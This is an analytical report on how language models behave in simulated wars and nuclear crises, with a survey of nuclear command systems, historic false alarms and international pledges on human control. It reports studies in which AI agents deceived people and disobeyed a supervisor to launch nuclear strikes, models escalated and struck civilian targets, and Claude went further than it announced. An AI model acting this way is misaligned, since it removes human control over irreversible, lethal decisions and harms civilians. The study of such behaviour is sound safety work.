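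GPT-4-Base had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack by writing: "We have it! Let's use it." Although no company would sell this version as an adviser, comparing it with models that had this training suggests that the training makes a large difference. Rivera and colleagues warn that users can undo it fairly easily.

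### Comparisons with experts and repeated questions

People also escalate in wargames, so a rising escalation score does not by itself show that a model is more dangerous than a general. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in similar games were more cautious, but they did not test human players themselves.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to the same simulated US–China crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options and that the answers shifted when the scenario changed. The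 Lamparth study is good evidence against simply replacing expert players with a model, but it can't show how experts and models would compare in a nuclear crisis.

According to Jensen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered language models' decisions in military crisis simulations. A staff that asks a model only once may therefore wrongly assume that it would give the same advice consistently.

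### Disobeying a supervisor

Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. They ran 14,400 simulations in a three-stage test with the models acting as agents, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being instructed to. In some cases a model disobeyed its supervisor's commands and launched a nuclear strike.

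An officer can reject a model's bad advice to attack, but an agent that disobeys the refusal takes the decision away from the officer. As with the planning agents described earlier, the most dependable protection is to give the model an account without permission to order a strike.

The results also suggest that better reasoning will not solve the problem. Models such as o1 work through a question in writing before they answer, and according to the survey, stronger reasoning often increased the risks. But a test of 14,400 runs also reveals very rare behaviour. A model that disobeyed once in 1,000 runs would do so about 14 times.

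### Strikes on civilians

In October 2025, Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to measure which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1 each played 30 games with six invented countries in an air conflict. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

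Llama-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Among these averages, only the difference between Llama-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. All three models attacked dual-use targets far more often, about 15 to 17 times per game. The region of the conflict made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

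Drinkall acknowledges that giving the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, but the models still avoided most of the civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions in a game. If they chose at random, about 42 of those would be strikes on civilian targets, whereas Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47. The models seem to distinguish civilian from military targets most of the time, but that isn't reliable enough for a system that recommends hundreds of targets a day.

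The strikes also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall used three past attacks to estimate civilian casualties for each dual-use and civilian target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, but the trend suggests that testing a model with only one question may miss how its advice changes during a long crisis.

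### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's move, announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 actions have scores that the models cannot see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. Tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on the battlefield, starts at 450.

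| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

*Out of 14 for each model: 12 games against rivals, plus both sides of the game against itself*

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulates accidents by giving nuclear actions a 5–15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended. In one game, GPT-5.2 was about to lose at a deadline and chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", which scored 725. The accident rule turned it into full nuclear war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these outcomes as GPT-5.2's choice,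 but the main text makes clear that they were accidents.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances in these games, and won 75% of those it played against other models. When there was no deadline, it used the weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. A safety test with no time limit could therefore have missed the model's most dangerous behaviour.

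The deadline may be only part of the explanation, because the scenarios also differed. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, whereas those with deadlines included crises over regime survival and fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate them.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting positions, in about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

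These results depend heavily on the rules. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. If both sides choose full nuclear war in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but one side can win by launching alone. A player that notices how territory is won has good reason to escalate and none to make concessions. In a real crisis, a leader who launched alone would have to expect retaliation against their own cities.

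The prompts also encouraged risk-taking. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated it when explaining why it had to act boldly. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which may have encouraged Gemini's erratic play. But every model played both leaders, and the differences between the models persisted. These differences are stronger evidence than the 20 games with nuclear use, because all three models played under the same rules.

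Claude also misled its opponents. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Bluffing an enemy is an ordinary part of crisis bargaining, so this is weak evidence that Claude would deceive its own commander.

It is not clear why models escalate so readily. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the training data contains more academic writing on how states escalate than on how they stop. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often described tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Neither study tested these explanations.

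### Advice on nuclear policy

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026 asks models to recommend an action to a named country, which is closer to how a staff might use a model. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon, wrote the benchmark and published the questions and the models' answers for others to check.

Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of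 nuclear force.

The two nuclear options together made up from 8% of ERNIE's answers to 23% of GLM's. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude never did.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models alone can't explain the contrast with Payne's games. In his games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in nine of its 14 appearances. A game gives a model many chances to do so, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the set-up, because a model playing to win has different incentives from one answering a single question.

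The models' answers also changed from run to run. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The team shuffled the order of the options each time, which may have caused some of the changes, but that order should not affect whether a model recommends a nuclear option.

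Inconsistent answers matter even if nuclear recommendations are fairly unusual. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a certain question. A staff that asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that answer. If ten staffs each ask once, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will get it. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers don't prove good judgment. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

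The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect national policy rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that imitates what a country would probably do may be useful for predicting an enemy's actions and still be dangerous as an adviser to that country's own leaders.

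A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it rejected cooperation on arms control in 69% of answers. When asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

### Ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025) provide the main counter-evidence in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can greatly reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model, using a scenario that starts without a crisis. They then changed either the prompt or the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

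| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. These are large effects for changes that take almost no effort. They also complicate comparisons between models in the original study, where Llama-2-Chat ran at a temperature of 0.5 and the others at 1.0.

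The experiment used one small model, so other models may respond differently, and it ran only ten games for each setting. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training as a hard test. They expect better results from more advanced models, which is plausible but untested. Escalation continued even with the changes, although the average escalation score on the final day was about 40% lower than without them.

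A more serious problem is that one model played all eight countries, so every country received the same instruction. A real government can tell its own model to consider de-escalation, but it cannot instruct its enemy's model. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained while its opponents were not, and it lost every time. His rules exaggerate the disadvantage of restraint, but a useful test would still give the instruction to only one side.

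Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommended talks would get an excellent score, even if an invading army were crossing the border. The aim should be to remove unnecessary escalation, but the score cannot distinguish unnecessary escalation from necessary defence.

A short instruction can also make a model less cautious. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. An officer who describes a crisis in alarming terms could unintentionally have the same effect.

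### From simulations to real command

No public evidence shows a language model deciding on its own to use force in a real conflict. The percentages in these studies are therefore not estimates of how likely an AI-assisted army is to start a war. A person still decides whether to attack after receiving a model's advice, although the experiments on automation bias show that people sometimes accept bad advice.

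The menus also offer far fewer options than real decision-makers have. An adviser can recommend waiting for more intelligence, consulting an ally or making a private offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of other answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave resembled a listed option with conditions attached, so the menu probably distorted the details of their choices more than the general direction.

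The fictional setting could distort the results in either direction. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but a country called Purple may still look like part of a game. A model that treats a crisis as a game may choose bolder actions than it would recommend to a real general. Conversely, it could mistake a real crisis for another exercise.

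Military systems also differ from the models in these studies because they have their own instructions, documents and tools, and sometimes additional training. These could make the advice more careful or weaken restraints in the commercial version. Results can change even between similar benchmarks. In a 2025 benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, seven older models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, most models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. The models, options and scenarios all changed, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

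The studies show that models can respond very differently to the same question. The Pentagon may therefore have changed how forceful Maven's advice was when it replaced Claude in the system, even though nobody had ordered a change of policy.

These studies also give commanders good reason to check whether a model's list of options includes any concessions. Payne's rules penalized concessions, so his result does not show that models would leave them out of real advice. A headquarters could check by giving its system a past crisis with the names changed and asking for options 20 times, with and without a deadline. Experienced officers could answer the same questions to provide the human comparison that most of these studies lack.

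## Nuclear command, control and communications

The nuclear crises in the previous section were simulated. In a real one, a government would depend on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision on nuclear use and transmit the order. No nuclear-armed government has said that it lets AI launch nuclear weapons, and several have promised not to allow it. It is much less settled how far governments may use software for the work before and after a leader's decision.

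### From a heat signal to a launch order

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. If several missiles were launched from Siberia, a US infrared satellite could detect the heat of their engines within about a minute. Software would distinguish this heat from other bright spots, such as fires, and estimate where the missiles were heading. Several minutes later, the missiles would be high enough for radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and Britain to detect them. Because the satellites detect heat and the radars detect echoes, something that causes a false reading in one should not normally cause one in the other.

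Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, then judge whether the warning is real. They check that the sensors are working, compare their readings and report how confident they are that North America is under attack. If they can't dismiss the warning, the Pentagon's command centre brings senior officers and officials, and then the president, into a conference call. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, explains the options.

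The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A president who wants to launch the land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them may have less than ten minutes. But submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so the president can wait and still retaliate. To give the order, the president reads out a code as proof of identity. The command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews, who check it against their own codes before they launch.

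Public statements give a rough picture of where AI comes in:

| Step | Who acts | Position of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensor operators | Software already helps to detect and track launches; better filtering of false tracks is in development |
| Assessment | NORAD officers | Proposed, to combine sensor data with intelligence |
| Conference | Senior officers, officials and the president | Strategic Command wants AI to speed up the information that people use |
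| Decision | The president | Ruled out |
| Order and launch | Command centres and crews | Human action required as a matter of policy; AI proposed for defending the networks |

Today's warning systems are semi-automated and rely on operators to interpret what they show, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would search across satellite, radar and intelligence data for connections analysts might miss. Neither development project is evidence that NORAD already relies on such software in a nuclear alert.

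General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. In 2025 he told Congress that his command would use AI to help people decide faster.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checking messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The policy does not bar AI from warning or assessment, and it sets no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

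The executive branch once had a broader rule. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Its 2024 framework prohibited agencies from removing that person, but President Trump has apparently since rescinded the framework. The policy in the authorization act still stands because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

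### Russia's Perimeter and China's warning system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. The system went on duty in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described how it works. Leaders activate it in a crisis, and it then monitors Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation. It also checks whether the links to the military leadership still work. If it detects explosions and the links are down, authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles.

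According to the officers, Perimeter left the decision to launch to the bunker crew. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic, an option that Soviet designers considered. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia does not publish the current design, so outsiders cannot confirm that the crew still has this role or tell whether newer software interprets the sensor data.

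Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trust it don't have to retaliate before they are sure of an attack. The crew decides whether to launch, but the software determines when they receive the authority to do so, and by then they have lost contact with anyone who could tell them that the sensors are wrong.

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept few of them ready to launch. The Pentagon believes that China is now moving toward an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. In its 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said that Chinese satellites could detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and that an alert could reach a command centre in three or four minutes. These are a rival's estimates, and China has not disclosed how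 much of the assessment of a possible attack its software performs.

Any new warning system is a concern because its operators have not yet learned to recognize its false alarms, a problem the Soviet Union had in 1983.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The missiles were part of a training scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and within minutes concluded that there was no attack.

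On 3 June 1980 the displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, again showed incoming missiles. The numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command centres. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. A similar alarm followed three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

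On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, with high confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Soviet radars did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors would have been under great pressure, but he could not have launched anything himself, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war.

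The errors arose at three different points: the data, the communications equipment and the sensor. In each case, people caught the error by comparing the warning with something that did not share the fault. In 1979 and 1980 they checked the original sensor readings. Petrov relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin.

These cases are encouraging, but they are a selective sample. Few historians would have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war, and governments may have kept other false alarms secret.

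### How often an alarm would be real

As with the launchers and lorries in the first section, most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

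The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows add a radar as good as the satellite system and count an alarm only when both systems raise it.

| Case | Attacks detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detection improves from 99% to 99.9% | 99.9 | 10,000 | 1% |
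| Crisis, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| Radar must agree, with independent errors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Radar must agree, but a tenth of the false alarms affect both | 98 | about 1,010 | 9% |

*Numbers for ten million days*

Even if false alarms were cut by a factor of ten, which would be a great achievement, ten out of 11 alarms would still be false. Detecting more real attacks would hardly help, because missed attacks were not the main problem. An officer who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may easily think an alarm means an attack is 99% certain, when on the starting assumptions the alarm is 99% likely to be false.

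The chance that an alarm is real also depends on events outside the warning system. The same alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, so officers have good reason to trust it more. But they will then be least inclined to doubt an alarm during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

This does not settle what a president should do. Nobody would ignore a 9% chance of an incoming nuclear attack, but it is a much better reason to check again, or to wait for radar data, than to launch.

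### The case for AI

The most direct argument for AI in early warning comes from the second row of the table. If software can remove nine false alarms in ten without hiding real launches, officers will face fewer emergencies and can take the remaining ones more seriously. Agahi describes two ways software could identify false alarms. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check a sensor's readings for patterns that suggest a malfunction.

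The old false alarms partly support this argument. A classifier trained on images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the false report of five missiles in 1983. However, the satellite system was new, so its designers had few such images to train on. An ordinary error check on the messages would have exposed the faulty chip of 1980 without AI.

The second attraction of AI is that it could save time. If software shortened the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to ask questions before the missiles arrived. But Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that fast AI could leave leaders with less time to deliberate and to calm a crisis, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. He also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately.

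With the same software, commanders could use the three minutes to contact a second radar station or bring the decision forward by three minutes. A government that expects an opponent's software to help it act faster will also feel that it has to act faster. Any gain in time therefore depends on written procedures, such as a rule that nobody may ask the president for a decision before the radars have reported.

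AI may also help defend the networks that carry warnings and orders. It could detect that a computer in a command centre has begun sending data somewhere unusual long before a person reading the logs would. This use seems the easiest to justify, provided the software only raises an alert. If it could also cut off suspect equipment by itself, as in the Army test described earlier, a mistake might block a genuine warning or a president's order to stop.

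### Scarce data, shared errors and the fear of a first strike

No large nuclear missile attack has happened, so developers have no data from one. They do have many examples of single launches from space flights, missile tests and recent wars. A model can therefore learn to recognize a rocket from real data, but for a surprise attack it has to rely on simulations, which include what planners believe about the enemy.

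Testing is also slow. Suppose a new program runs for 1,000 days without a false alarm. If its true rate were still one false alarm per 1,000 days, it would have a 37% chance of doing this, so the result would be only weak evidence of a tenfold improvement. Engineers can replay old sensor data to get results sooner, but this tests the program only against situations that have already occurred.

Sensors can share errors, just as reviewers of the same target file can. In the last two rows of the table, the second sensor loses nearly all of its value if even a tenth of the false alarms affect both. This could happen if one AI model processed both the satellite and radar data, or if two models had learned from the same simulations. An enemy could also corrupt the data. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that former military officials are among those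 who warn of such "poisoning" of nuclear decision systems.

Software that correctly identifies a launch may still misjudge its purpose. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Even a perfect rocket classifier would have raised the same alarm, because the rocket was real. Agahi argues more generally that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

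AI outside NC3 can also make nuclear war more likely. The software that finds the mobile launcher in the first section could look for launchers that carry nuclear missiles, and similar tools could search the sea for submarines. Countries hide these weapons so that no enemy can destroy them all in a surprise attack. A government that believes its weapons are no longer hidden may decide in a crisis that it has to use them before they are destroyed.

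Such an attack seems less tempting than this fear suggests, because some launchers would probably survive. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of locating each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of finding all 100 would be only about 0.6%. Moving launchers are also hard to hit. A US Air Force study after the 1991 Gulf War could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, although sensors have improved enormously since then.

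But the country that owns the launchers doesn't know whether its enemy's success rate is 50% or 95%, or whether missile defences could stop the last five. It might respond by putting its missiles on higher alert or by letting lower-ranking officers launch them if contact with the capital fails. Both responses are dangerous even if the enemy's software works badly and the enemy never planned to attack. A country's promise to keep people in charge of its own launches does not reassure its enemy about this use of AI.

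### Why a person at the final decision is not enough

In all three false alarms, people in warning and command centres caught the error, and no leader had to decide whether to retaliate. A rule that reserves only the final decision for the president or the general secretary would not have required humans to do this checking. A government could automate everything Petrov did and still truthfully say that a human controls the use of nuclear weapons.

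The president would then depend on information he or she can't check. If software has combined the satellite and radar data into one line on a screen, the president may not learn that the radars detected nothing. With a few minutes to decide, a president is even less likely than a targeting officer to overcome automation bias. Having a language model draft the options could also push the decision toward escalation, because these models have often escalated in simulated nuclear crises.

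After the decision, someone has to confirm that the order is genuine, and crews have to be able to recognise a false one. An intruder who could imitate a valid order could bypass the president, which is presumably why Congress included message checking in its policy.

People at the earlier steps also need data that the software has not processed. For instance, NORAD could keep one display of the original sensor readings and require an officer to look at it before reporting high confidence. That would preserve the check that worked in 1979 and 1980.

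### What governments have promised

The public pledges cover different parts of the sequence:

| Date | Who | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole |
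| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made such a statement with the United States, and it has some value because each government can now cite it against the other. But the statement includes no means of verification and does not cover the use of AI in warning, assessment or transmission.

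The three Western powers promised more, because their promise covers "informing" a decision, which includes much of what NORAD does. How much more they promised depends on what counts as "critical". A program that filters out false tracks could count as critical, since a mistake might hide a real missile, or as routine signal processing that needs nobody's approval.

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

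### The vote of December 2025

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, all except China, India and Pakistan. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained.

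In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States jointly said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the same paragraph they repeated their promise of human control. The complaint has some basis, because the Assembly mentioned benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not for early warning. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about how AI might reduce nuclear risk but voted in favour, while Japan abstained for a similar reason.

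A lack of balance therefore probably does not fully explain the three votes against. A government that accepts human control but dislikes the rest of a text can abstain, as Japan did. The three governments may have worried about the demand for control over whole systems, which goes further than their own pledge, or about the request to publish their policies, but they gave neither reason in their joint statement.

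Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance between nuclear powers, and that those powers should be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

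He was right about the definitions. Switzerland supported the text but told the United Nations First Committee that it did not address the particular problems of ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, and thought one paragraph mixed general computer faults with dangers specific to AI (*First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). But even without an exact definition of AI, states can agree that no machine may order a nuclear strike, as the United States and China did in 2024. Russia's argument for leaving the subject to the nuclear powers is also weak, because the fallout and famine from a nuclear war would reach other countries.

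Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to attract nuclear-armed states, which rejected it anyway. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, see "grave danger" in those states' refusal to support it. The votes show that these governments do not want other countries to set rules for their nuclear systems, but they are poor evidence that any of them plans to automate a launch, since several repeated their promises not to.

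### India's statement and the talks of 2026

On 19 October 2026 the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He added that India supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*). News India Times (2026) describes this as a call for a human in the loop, but the quoted words cover only the decision to use the weapons. Tewari also repeated India's no-first-use policy and offered to turn it into a multilateral legal commitment, but he made no such offer for the principle that humans should decide on nuclear use.

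In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda. As of early December, no result of a 2026 vote on nuclear command appears to be public, although the committee would normally have finished voting by then.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but no public description of it appears to mention nuclear command. Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

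A nuclear strike is a major military action, so on a plain reading this understanding would cover the decision to launch. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and his account comes from a television interview rather than a published agreement. Being "involved" is also a weaker standard than the "human control" of 2024, because a person who watches a launch sequence is involved in it. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

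Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin the same day. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). In a joint declaration, they affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. A summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *APEC Summit* (2026), lists no provision on AI.

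Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear use during the summit. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and no such agreement appears to have followed. The article also reports that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are holding closed consultations on AI risks, which would suit Russia's wish to limit discussion of the subject to states with nuclear weapons.

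Any agreement would be hard to verify because the software in a command centre, unlike a missile silo, is not visible to satellites. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to keep launch systems physically separate from networks that run AI, with data reaching a command centre only through one-way links with a human operator in between. This separation would stop an analysis program from sending a launch order, and inspectors could check a cable more easily than an AI model. But the program's mistakes would still reach the people who decide whether to launch.
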